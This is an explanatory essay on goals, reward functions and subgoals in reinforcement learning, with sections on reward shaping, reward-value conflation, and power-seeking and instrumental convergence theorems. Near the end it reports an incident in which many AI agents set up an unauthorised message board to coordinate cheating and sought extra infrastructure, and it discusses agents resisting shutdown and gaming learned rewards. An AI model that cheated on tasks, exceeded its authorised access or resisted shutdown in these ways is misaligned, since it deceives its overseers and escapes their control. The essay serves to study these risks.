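To get from the axiom to a reward, let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the single step t. The equation becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), which is the reward for step t plus the discounted utility of what follows. Bowling and colleagues prove that an ordering can be described this way if and only if it satisfies all five axioms. The discount may vary from step to step, so the theorem also covers tasks that end and tasks without discounting.

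Deadlines violate the fifth axiom. Suppose the clinic closes after four moves and the courier cares only about arriving in time. From the depot, the bridge and the road are equally good. If the courier first waits one move, the road is too slow and the bridge is better. Multiplying a difference of zero by any factor still gives zero, so no reward on states and actions matches these preferences. If the state includes a clock, a reward of 1 for arriving by the fourth move and 0 for arriving later matches them.

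### A task that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from the behaviour that someone wants. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and has to choose a reward that will get a learner, Bob, to do it. The task can take three forms:

- **A set of acceptable policies** divides the deterministic policies into good and bad.
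- **An ordering of policies** can also distinguish excellent from merely adequate ones, and may leave some pairs unranked.
- **An ordering of trajectories** ranks histories of a fixed length. For example, Alice may want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or else a subgoal within twenty.

A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set has the highest possible value at the start and all other policies have lower values. Under a looser standard, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

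Abel and colleagues prove that each form includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their example has two states and two actions, and it is easy to adapt to the courier. Suppose the courier now shuttles between the depot and the clinic, with a choice of a north bridge (N) and a south bridge (S) at each end. Every crossing takes one move. The task is to go out by one bridge and come back by the other. If the courier goes out by bridge x and returns by bridge y, its policy is worth

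V(x,y) = [r(depot,x) + γ r(clinic,y)] / (1 − γ²)

Whatever the rewards are, it follows that

V(N,S) + V(S,N) = V(N,N) + V(S,S)

because both sides contain the same four rewards. The task needs both policies on the left to beat both policies on the right, which would make the left-hand sum larger. So no reward works, whatever the discount factor and even under the looser standard.

The fifth axiom rules this task out too. The courier prefers to return by the south bridge if it went out by the north, and by the north bridge if it went out by the south. Under the axiom, an earlier step can shrink or remove a preference but cannot reverse it.

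Alice might accept one policy and reject another that differs only in a state neither policy ever reaches. No reward can express this task, because the two policies produce identical histories. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases from the start, since in their account a goal concerns what happens.

### How common are such tasks?

The shuttling courier has four deterministic policies, which form 15 non-empty sets. A Markov reward can express 9 of these sets under the strict standard and 13 under the looser one. The two it cannot express under either standard are "use different bridges" and "use the same bridge both ways".

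For larger problems, Abel and colleagues generated small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could express. The share that a reward could express fell as the sets grew and as the policies in them became less alike, and it was clearly higher under the looser standard. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may depend on the environments they chose. Random sets of policies are also a poor sample of the tasks people want done, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often a designer would run into this problem.

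The test for whether a reward can rank the acceptable policies above all others is a linear programme. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy collects it, so "this policy beats that one" is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The programme only has to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single state. This is enough because a series of one-state improvements leads from any policy to an optimal one, and a series that starts outside the acceptable set has to pass through one of these neighbours. The test takes polynomial time and finds a suitable reward if one exists.

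Abel and colleagues tried the method on a grid with a goal and a fire, where moves sometimes slip sideways. They chose two very cautious policies. Next to the fire, an agent following either policy never steers towards the goal, but moves at right angles to that direction until a slip carries it towards the goal. A learning agent quickly learned one of these policies from the constructed reward. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, favoured different policies.

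A reward that works in one environment may fail in another. Suppose an agent is told to press button 1 in room A and button 2 in room B. In one building, button 1 keeps the agent where it is and button 2 moves it to the other room, so an agent that follows the instruction ends up in A and stays there. In a second building the buttons are swapped, so the agent ends up in B and stays there. A reward for being in A works in the first building and a reward for being in B works in the second, but no reward that depends only on the room works in both. The same instruction is a different goal in each building if we describe it by its results.

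### Which sets of policies can be exactly optimal?

The slacks used earlier to certify a policy also determine which sets of policies a reward can make exactly optimal. A policy is optimal from every state if and only if it always takes tight actions. So each state has a list of permitted actions, and the optimal set contains every policy that chooses only from those lists. Conversely, a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others makes any such set exactly optimal. The shuttling courier has three possible lists at each end (north, south or both), which gives the 9 sets above. "Use different bridges" isn't one of the 9, because it permits both bridges at each end but excludes the two policies that use the same bridge both ways.

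A reward makes several different behaviours optimal only if their values tie exactly. Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that if a reward that depends only on the state is drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability 1 all optimal policies visit any given state equally often, when later visits count for less. A designer who wants several different behaviours to be equally good therefore has to set the numbers exactly right, because a small error will single out one of them.

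The set of optimal policies also depends on the discount factor, γ. Turner shows that as γ goes from 0 to 1, the set changes only finitely many times, and that the old and new optimal policies tie at each change. In the lost-parcel version of the courier's problem, the best route switches from the bridge to the road at a γ of about 0.84. When each action has only one possible result, a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere never causes such a switch, because the shortest route is best at any γ. When results are uncertain, even this simple reward describes different goals at different discount factors.

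### Adding a memory

Temporal logic can express the two-bridge task easily:

□[(out by north → ○ back by south) and (out by south → ○ back by north)]

The formula is true of a history in which every round trip uses both bridges. Subramani and colleagues use an ordering with the same structure when they compare temporal logic with Markov rewards. But the courier's ordinary reward ranks the bridge above the road and the road above staying at the depot, and a formula can't express that ranking when results are certain, because it only separates success from failure.

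A reward machine combines the two approaches. It is a small automaton that tracks progress and gives rewards based on it. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) explains that an MDP with a reward machine is equivalent to a larger MDP whose states are pairs (s,u) of a world state and a memory state. The world behaves as before, and a fixed rule updates u after each move. For the shuttling courier, u records which bridge the courier used on the way out. The clinic becomes two states, "at the clinic via north" and "at the clinic via south", and the courier gets a reward of 1 for returning by the other bridge. With γ = 0.9, using different bridges has a value of 0.9/0.19, or about 4.74, and using the same bridge both ways has a value of 0.

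Memory matters even more when the agent sees only part of its situation. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an example in which an agent has to visit the toilet, then go to a lime-green room and sit on the sofa. If it sits down too early, the episode ends without a reward. The reward depends on a part of the state that the agent's current observation doesn't reveal. The agent can work it out from the order of its past observations, which takes only one bit of memory.

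Sometimes no amount of memory is enough, because the agent never observes what its reward depends on. The courier in the fog, for example, can't calculate from its own observations whether it has earned a reward, but someone inside the clinic can. Bowling and colleagues cover this case in a version of their theorem where the ordering applies to the designer's observations and the designer sends the agent its reward.

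A reward machine has finitely many memory states, so it can't express every condition on a history. For example, a courier that has to keep its deliveries to two clinics equal in the long run may need to remember an arbitrarily large difference between the two counts. In principle the state could record the whole history, and the trivial reward from the start of this section would then be Markov. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so an agent would rarely see the same state twice and could learn little from experience.

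### Goals that break the other axioms

A larger state doesn't help if the goal violates one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a constraint on an average can violate independence. For example, the courier with a toll budget prefers the road to the bridge because the bridge alone exceeds the budget. But the preference reverses when each option is mixed half and half with the road. The road mixed with itself is still worth 0.729, while the mixture of bridge and road just meets the budget and is worth 0.8145. Under any single reward, the mixture's value is the average of the two routes' values, so it can't be higher than both.

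Continuity fails if the courier puts the probability of delivery above everything else. Completeness fails if an agent regards two outcomes as incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that anyone who writes a reward function rules out both kinds of goals, often without noticing.

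Several rewards together can express goals that a single reward can't. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a collection of Markov rewards that characterises it. For the two-bridge task, one reward could count north crossings and another south crossings, and each discounted total would have to be at least 4. At γ = 0.9, using different bridges gives totals of about 5.3 and 4.7, while using the same bridge both ways gives 10 and 0. But a courier that tosses a coin on the first day and then always uses the winning bridge has expected totals of 5 and 5, which meet both requirements even though it never does what the task requires. The method is therefore only reliable for policies that don't randomise.

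An agent can have an optimal policy even when no reward captures its goal. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) proves this by working directly from preferences, in settings where the agent sees only part of its situation. For example, the courier that puts delivery above everything else should take the road if a failed crossing loses the parcel.

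Whether such cases refute the reward hypothesis depends on what counts as a goal. Violations of transitivity are easy to dismiss as confusion, but a company that limits its couriers' average spending on tolls has a clear goal. The hypothesis therefore seems false as a claim about everything people mean by goals. It remains a good working assumption for the many goals that satisfy the axioms once the state includes enough memory.

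### What a reward means

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare goals with sentences. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but the same meaning. Similarly, they treat a reward function as the form of a goal and the preferences it induces over policies as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, since changing the unit of reward doesn't change any preference.

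Goals with the same meaning can differ in how easy they are to use. Abel and Ho point out that "cook at home more" is easier to plan for than "eat out less", because it is easier to start with one dish than with all the restaurants to avoid. Similarly, Markov rewards are popular because they let an agent calculate values backwards, one step at a time.

Abel and Ho also compare what different goal languages can express. They list long-run average reward as more expressive than Markov reward, but this can't be true in every case. Subramani and colleagues found an ordering that discounted Markov reward can express and long-run average reward can't, because a single visit to some place can change a discounted total but not an average over an unlimited future.

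### Telic states

The accounts so far start with states and use the goal to assign values to them. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023) starts with the goal and derives the states from it. It adopts Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal as a preference ordering over distributions of histories, which it calls experiences. All distributions that are equally good for the goal form one telic state (from the Greek *telos*, "end"). The goal therefore determines which differences between experiences the agent needs to represent.

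*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of a walk to the park. If you care only about getting there, all routes belong to the same telic state. If you also want a coffee on the way, the routes that pass your favourite café form a separate one. The paper traces the idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who argued that we group things under one concept because they serve the same purpose. For a thirsty person, for example, anything you can drink from is a cup.

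An agent can learn by moving its policy towards a telic state it wants to reach. Amir and colleagues measure how far the policy's distribution of experiences is from the nearest distribution in that telic state, then adjust the policy to reduce the distance. In a game with two levers, this rule leads to probability matching, in which the agent divides its choices between the levers. Experimenters have observed the same pattern in repeated choices between two options. The rule may therefore describe behaviour well, but an agent that only wants as many wins as possible should always pull the better lever.

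Amir and colleagues also applied their framework to rats that chose between two wells of sugar water. They described each rat's goal as a weighted sum of the differences between large and small amounts, short and long delays, and right and left choices. Compared with simulated rats that chose at random, the real ones had significantly larger weights for amount and delay, but not for side. However, a weighted count of observations and actions is an ordinary undiscounted reward, so the experiment doesn't show that animals have goals that rewards can't express. The 2025 paper suggests that play and curiosity may be better candidates for such goals.

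### Goals as models of a desired world

In *On Goal-Models* (2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes replacing utility functions with goal-models. A goal-model is the same kind of thing as a world model, but it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" because they score every possible world, usually by a few simple features. He calls goal-models "local but deep". For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of how every part of a cathedral should fit together, but have no sensible way to score all the cathedrals that fall short of it. The architect can still keep moving towards the ideal, just as a guided rocket corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

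Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate", in part because it is unclear what a world model is. One common answer is that a world model is anything that generates predictions of observations. Ngo compares this to defining a parliament as something that generates laws, which leaves out how its members reach agreement. The steering picture also works best when the goal is close. A school student who wants to run a large company can't simply steer towards that, and first has to choose between plans by how likely they are to succeed.

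A utility function is useful for choosing between uncertain plans. The courier can't use a model of the parcel safely at the clinic to decide whether to accept a 30% risk of losing it in return for an earlier delivery. If the courier's choices between such gambles satisfy the axioms, they define a utility function anyway. Ngo suggests that which gamble to take may be the wrong question for a great artist. An artist who refuses to compare the options violates completeness, so neither a utility function nor a reward can describe the artist's whole goal.

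## How do goals give rise to subgoals?

To reach a goal, an agent usually has to pass through situations that the goal doesn't mention. The courier gets no reward for being on the bridge, and when the result of every move is certain, the bridge's value of 1 comes entirely from the reward for reaching the clinic. The action value, Q(s,a), is the sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows, and the second term is the action's instrumental worth. The two terms are 0 and 0.9 for going from the depot to the bridge, and 1 and 0 for going from the bridge to the clinic.

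Possessions can have instrumental worth, just as information did in the example of the courier's phone call. Suppose the bridge has a locked gate. At the depot, a courier with the key can expect 0.9 and a courier without it can expect 0.729, so the key is worth 0.171. Getting the key is a sensible subgoal if the drawbacks of getting it total less than that.

### When a subgoal lapses

The key is worth nothing if the bridge closes. It is also worth nothing if one crossing in five loses the parcel, because the courier should then take the road whether or not it has the key. In that case the bridge has a value of 0.8, which is higher than the depot's 0.729, but the courier still shouldn't go there because the extra move reduces the 0.8 to 0.72. So a state can have a higher value than the current one and still not be worth heading for.

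The agent's policy matters too. A courier that always takes the road gains nothing from the key, however good the bridge is.

Subgoals often form chains, and a whole chain can lapse at once. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants chocolate from a supermarket and pockets the car keys to drive there. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate. Driving there, getting into the car and carrying the keys are now pointless. The person still wants chocolate, so they order a chocolate pizza.

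Yudkowsky regards instrumental value as a shortcut for planning. If B usually leads to C however the agent reaches B, the agent can plan how to reach B separately from how to get from B to C. The shortcut fails when it matters how the agent reaches B. For example, someone who wants to drive to the shop has to get into the car, but shouldn't do so by ripping off the door with a steam shovel. A Markov decision process (MDP) avoids this problem if its states are detailed enough, because sitting in an intact car and sitting in a wrecked one are then different states with different values.

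### Paying for subgoals

An agent that learns by trial and error may wander for a long time before it first reaches its goal and gets any reward. Designers therefore often add rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) illustrate how this can go wrong with a football robot that gets a reward for scoring and an extra one for reaching the ball. The robot may get so much reward from touching the ball that it has no reason to score.

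Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The same problem can arise for the courier. Suppose it earns a bonus of 0.3 whenever it enters the bridge, and can turn back to the depot from there. Delivering the parcel earns 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. Going back and forth forever earns the bonus on every second move, which totals 0.3/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.58, so the courier never delivers the parcel. With a bonus of 0.2, going back and forth would earn about 1.05 and delivering would earn 1.1, so the courier would still deliver it.

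In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid the trap without having to find a safe size for the bonus. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following payment to the reward for each move from s to s′:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward for entering a state with a high potential, but loses it again on leaving. Suppose the bridge has a potential of 1/3 and all other states have a potential of 0. The courier still gains 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 for entering the bridge, but now loses 1/3 on the next move. Discounted by one step, that loss is also 0.3, so the courier gains nothing by going back and forth. Delivering the parcel earns 0.3 + 0.9 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.9, the same as without shaping.

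To see why this always works, add up the extra payments along any history s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term except the last. After T moves, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). With a finite number of states and γ below 1, the first part shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). Every history from the same starting state therefore receives the same extra total. The average over histories must be the same too, so the result also holds when actions have uncertain results:

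V′_π(s) = V_π(s) − Φ(s)

Here V′_π is the value of policy π with the extra rewards. These rewards change every policy's value by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that both optimal and near-optimal policies therefore remain so. An observer also can't tell from the behaviour of a reward-maximising agent whether it is maximising the original rewards or the rewards with the extra ones added.

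If the shaping rewards stop when the task ends, the clinic needs a potential of 0. Otherwise, the leftover term γᵀΦ(clinic) would depend on when the courier arrived. Without discounting, the proof also requires every policy to finish the task eventually.

The ideal potential is V*. An action's average reward, including the reward added by the potential, is then r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) − V*(s), which is minus the action's slack. At the depot, taking the bridge gives 0 and taking the road gives −0.171, so a courier that looked only one move ahead would still choose correctly. A designer who knew V* wouldn't need to train the agent, but a rough estimate of V* can also serve as a potential. In one test problem that Klassen describes, an agent has to collect four flags in order before going to its goal. The potential rises with each flag, and the state records which flags the agent has,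 so it can't collect the same flag twice.

Rewarding subgoals in this way doesn't change the optimal policy in any environment. According to Brown University's slides, any shaping reward that doesn't come from a potential changes the optimal policy in at least one MDP. Such a reward may still leave the optimal policy unchanged in a particular environment, as the courier's bonus of 0.2 does.

### Mistaking value for reward

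Designers often train a system to infer a reward from people's choices instead of writing one by hand, and these choices may reflect instrumental goals. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

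Marklund and colleagues define a proxy reward r̂ as conflating reward and value if, apart from its unit and zero point, it is a mixture of the two:

c r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) r(s) + β V*(s)

Here c is positive, k is any constant, and β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. The definition assumes that r and V* are not already equivalent. Unlike potential-based shaping, this proxy rewards the agent for as long as it stays in a valuable state and subtracts nothing when it leaves.

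The main example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal has a reward of −1, and the terminal goal has a large reward, M. In the common state, the action "move" leads to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise has no effect. From the instrumental goal, "move" always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state. In either of the first two states, the action "stay" keeps the agent where it is.

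The agent's task is to maximise its average reward per step. Let M = 20 and ε = 1/15. An agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step. Always moving is the best possible policy, and the worst is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Without discounting, V* is the total amount by which the agent's future rewards exceed this average. Only differences in value between states matter, so the common state can have a value of 0. The table includes a proxy with β = 0.15.

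| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.76 | 1.66 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.88 | 19.83 |

The instrumental goal is nearly as valuable as the terminal goal because it is only one step away. Under the proxy, always moving earns an average of (1.66 + 19.83)/17, or about 1.26 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1.66 per step. The agent therefore stays there and gets the worst possible true reward, even though the terminal goal still has by far the highest proxy reward.

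With these numbers, the agent goes wrong once β is above about 0.126. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same happens for any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Every policy that is optimal under the proxy then has a true average reward of −1. Roughly speaking, staying at the instrumental goal yields a proxy reward of βM per step. An agent that always moves reaches the terminal goal only about once every 1/ε steps, so it gets about εM per step. When M is large, staying yields more proxy reward if β is greater than ε. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, a β of just over 0.002 is enough.

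Learning from human choices can conflate reward and value much more than slightly. The usual method shows people pairs of short histories and assumes that they tend to choose the one with the higher total reward. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count the value of the state in which each history ends. If both histories consist of one move from the same state, the reward for that state cancels out, and the choice depends only on the difference in value between the two end states. The learner attributes this difference to reward, so with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, its learned reward equals V* plus a constant, and β is 1. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, this leads to the worst policy for any M above about 1.08. Longer histories produce a mixture of reward and value instead.

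The paper identifies two properties that make an environment vulnerable:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

An agent may pursue a subgoal at the expense of the goal it serves. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues imagine a similar problem with an AI therapist that treats compulsive hand-washing. Human therapists ask patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. A system that learned from their sessions might keep asking for only one minute, because a cured patient would leave and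 bring no more reward.

Their theorem applies only to the three-state example, and they expect real learned rewards to be messier than an exact mixture of r and V*. But the example does show that a proxy's values can look sensible even when it fails completely. One possible solution is to reward the agent for the quality of its action, Q*(s,a) − V*(s), instead of the value of its state. Shaping with V* does this, so the optimal policies stay the same. But according to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and others found in 2024 that agents did poorly in several environments when the learned reward only approximated this quantity.

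### Do different goals call for the same subgoals?

Some subgoals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, seem useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that very different agents would therefore pursue many of the same subgoals. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. It matters for AI safety because, if it is right, people could predict some of an AI system's behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, without knowing its terminal goals.

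Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) prove a version of the thesis for MDPs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose the courier comes to a fork. The left road leads to car park X, and the right road leads to a junction where the courier can choose between car parks Y and Z. All three are equally far away, and the courier has to stay in the one it enters. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the car parks. Turning left is best in the two where X has the highest reward, and turning right is best in the other four.

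The general proof uses the same symmetry. Turning right gives the agent a copy of everything that turning left does, plus something more. If a reward function makes left better than right, swapping the rewards of X and Y makes right better than left. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, and no two share a partner. Right is optimal for "most" reward functions in the sense that, among the ways of rearranging any given set of rewards, at least as many favour right as favour left.

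Turner and colleagues measure power by how well an agent can expect to do from a state when its reward function is drawn at random. Leaving out the reward for the present state, which the agent can't change, they define

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the junction has a power of 2/3, the expected maximum of two such numbers. X has a power of 1/2. Turning right is therefore power-seeking, and it is also optimal for most reward functions.

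For agents that maximise average reward, a related theorem requires less symmetry in the environment. Such an agent tends to go where it has more long-run options. A shutdown state offers only one, because the agent can never leave it. If the rewards are all different and there are 1,000 other states in which the agent could remain, shutdown is best for at most about one in 1,000 arrangements of the rewards. For similar reasons, most reward functions on the states of Pac-Man make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

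These results assume that the agent follows an optimal policy in a finite MDP and sees the whole state. The environment must also have the right symmetries, which irregular random effects can break. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements of the rewards may be more likely than others in practice, and give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. The form of the goal also matters. The courier has only one delivery to make, so after reaching the clinic it has nothing left to earn and no reason to resist a shutdown.

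### Objections to convergence

Much of the philosophical debate concerns the difference between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help with many of his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Similarly, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because that would delay the delivery.

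Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. In his model, each possible outcome includes the action that led to it, so Sia may care about how she reaches a result. He proves that in a single decision, however complicated, Sia is as likely to prefer option A to option B as B to A. With three or more options, under a stronger assumption about how her desires vary, she is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance.

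When decisions come in sequence, Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for a different one each day, and the game ends when she takes a prize. Today's prize is unlikely to be better than all the later ones, so she will probably wait. This agrees with the result of Turner and colleagues. (Gallow's third bias, towards keeping her present desires, raises separate questions about whether a rational agent should preserve its goals.)

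But keeping options open can sometimes mean risking death. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, random desires make her more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. Gallow also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

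Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that it matters how far agents would go to gain power. Most people pursue some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody tries to take over the world. Predicting that AI systems will disempower humanity requires showing that many agents would pursue power to that extreme, and Thorstad argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't show this. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that such arguments also need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and finds that neither of the two kinds of account he considers supports the conclusion that AI systems would be dangerous.

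Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He allows agents to have any utility function over final outcomes, rather than assuming that they maximise discounted rewards. He finds that power is still a convergent subgoal, but that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power unless one knows what the agent wants. For example, there may be no general answer as to whether a van or a radio would give a courier more power. The thesis is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining almost absolute power.

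So the formal results support only the modest claim that, other things being equal, more goals favour keeping options open than giving them up. They don't show how often a real agent's goals will do so, because nobody chooses those goals by rearranging rewards at random. Finding that out requires evidence about real systems. In 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated an incident in which OpenAI had unintentionally given AI agents tasks that they couldn't solve legitimately. More than 1,200 agents set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that the agents also worked hard to get better internet infrastructure, often because it might be generally useful rather than because they had a specific plan for it. A single incident can't show how common this behaviour is, but it is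 the kind that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

### Is the distinction real?

All of this assumes that an agent's terminal goals are separate from its instrumental ones. Richard Ngo, who proposed goal-models, thinks this misdescribes real agents. He compares terminal goals with genes such as those for chlorophyll, which are so important to plants that evolution hardly ever changes them. Other genes seem to exist to pass them on. The chlorophyll genes have no special status in evolution, though calling them "terminal genes" would lead to some correct predictions. They are hard to replace because they came first and so much now depends on them.

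Ngo believes that human values develop in a similar way. People start with a few early values and find strategies for achieving them. These strategies become values themselves and lead to further strategies. On this view, it is enough to describe which goals have power over which others, and which are easiest to replace. Evolved desires fit this picture. Marklund and colleagues mention that evolutionary biology often explains the desires for food and play as instrumental goals that became hardwired, even though they are only indirectly related to genetic fitness.

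Several people have replied to Ngo that the distinction is still useful. One argument is that instrumental goals depend on beliefs. Someone who eats spinach only because it is healthy would stop if they learned it wasn't, while someone who likes the taste would have no such reason to stop. Another is that many people work for years in jobs they never grow to love, and that people can love something the first time they try it, before it has served any other purpose.

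A third reply compares a mind to a growing company. The founders hire people, who hire more people. The founders usually dismiss those who no longer help, but some employees become hard to dismiss, and eventually the staff may push the founders around. The reply accepts much of Ngo's description but questions whether the change is good. If the founders could press a button that kept the company true to its original purpose with no downside, it seems they should.

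Ngo argues that an agent can't create a new goal without making it partly terminal, just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. One critic objected that this is a drawback, and that an agent should avoid creating new goals whenever it can work out what to do directly from its existing ones. The courier can do this because its map has only six states. Agents in more complicated worlds have to rely on subgoals that they can't keep rechecking, and an agent that never rechecks a subgoal may keep pursuing it after it has stopped being useful.

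## Can any behaviour be explained as the pursuit of a goal?

Any behaviour can be explained as the pursuit of a goal if any reward function counts as a goal. Every policy in a Markov decision process is optimal for a reward function that gives 0 for each action the policy sometimes takes in a given state and −1 for every other action. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use this reward function to prove the result in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. No reward is above 0, so no policy can earn a total above 0. The given policy never takes a penalised action, so it earns 0 from every state, whatever the transition probabilities are.

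Suppose the courier always waits at the depot. If waiting earns a reward of 0 and setting out earns −1, no courier could do better. When rewards are assigned this way to match a policy that picks a single action in each state, that policy is the only one that is optimal from every state, because any other policy takes a penalised action somewhere. A reward of 0 for every action would instead make all policies optimal.

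These rewards don't single out a policy that randomises. If the courier takes the bridge on 99 days out of 100 and the road on the other, both actions get a reward of 0, so tossing a coin or always taking the road is also optimal.

This doesn't contradict the earlier result that no Markov reward can express "use different bridges". That task required a reward that ranked two policies above two others, whereas here a reward only has to suit one policy. The policy doesn't have to be Markov. Skalse and colleagues note that a 2018 paper by Leike and others contains a version in which policies and rewards may depend on the whole history. McGregor and colleagues prove a similar result for agents with beliefs, showing that every system can be described in some way in terms of goals and beliefs.

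### Rewards for states only

The construction works by attaching rewards to actions. If the reward can depend only on the state, an action's value, Q(s,a), depends on the action only through its transition probabilities. Two actions with the same transition probabilities in a state therefore have the same value there under every such reward. Suppose the courier sounds its horn whenever it crosses the bridge, and the horn has no effect on where it ends up. No reward for being in certain places can make sounding the horn better than crossing silently, so the horn-sounding policy can be optimal only if crossing silently is optimal too.

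A state-only reward also links the courier's choices in different places. Suppose the courier can go directly to either the bridge or the first road stop from both the depot and a nearby garage. The courier chooses the bridge from the depot but the road stop from the garage. Both choices depend on whether being on the bridge has a higher value than being at the road stop, so a state-only reward can't make both strictly best, though a reward on actions easily can.

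How much this rules out depends on what the state includes. If the state includes whether the courier has just sounded its horn, a state-only reward can favour sounding it after all. If the state includes the whole history, the restriction rules out nothing. Anyone testing whether an agent has a goal about states must therefore first choose how to describe those states.

### Coherence arguments

The same question is behind a long dispute in AI safety. Some researchers have argued that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility, because others could exploit them if they didn't. From this they infer that such systems are likely to acquire resources and resist being shut down.

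The usual example of exploitation is a money pump. Suppose the courier prefers a van to a motorbike, a motorbike to a bicycle, and a bicycle to a van, and will pay £1 for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with a van, pays to swap it for a bicycle, then for a motorbike, and then for the original van, and ends up with the same van and £3 less. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, calls a strategy dominated if some other strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation. The courier's strategy is dominated because it could have kept both the van and the £3.

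Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies that this doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, because a utility function can apply to whole histories. If the history in which the courier makes all three swaps has a utility of 1 and all others have 0, the courier has achieved exactly what it wanted. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* says that any observed behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent's utility function could rate that history above all others. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't rule this out, since its outcomes can be histories too.

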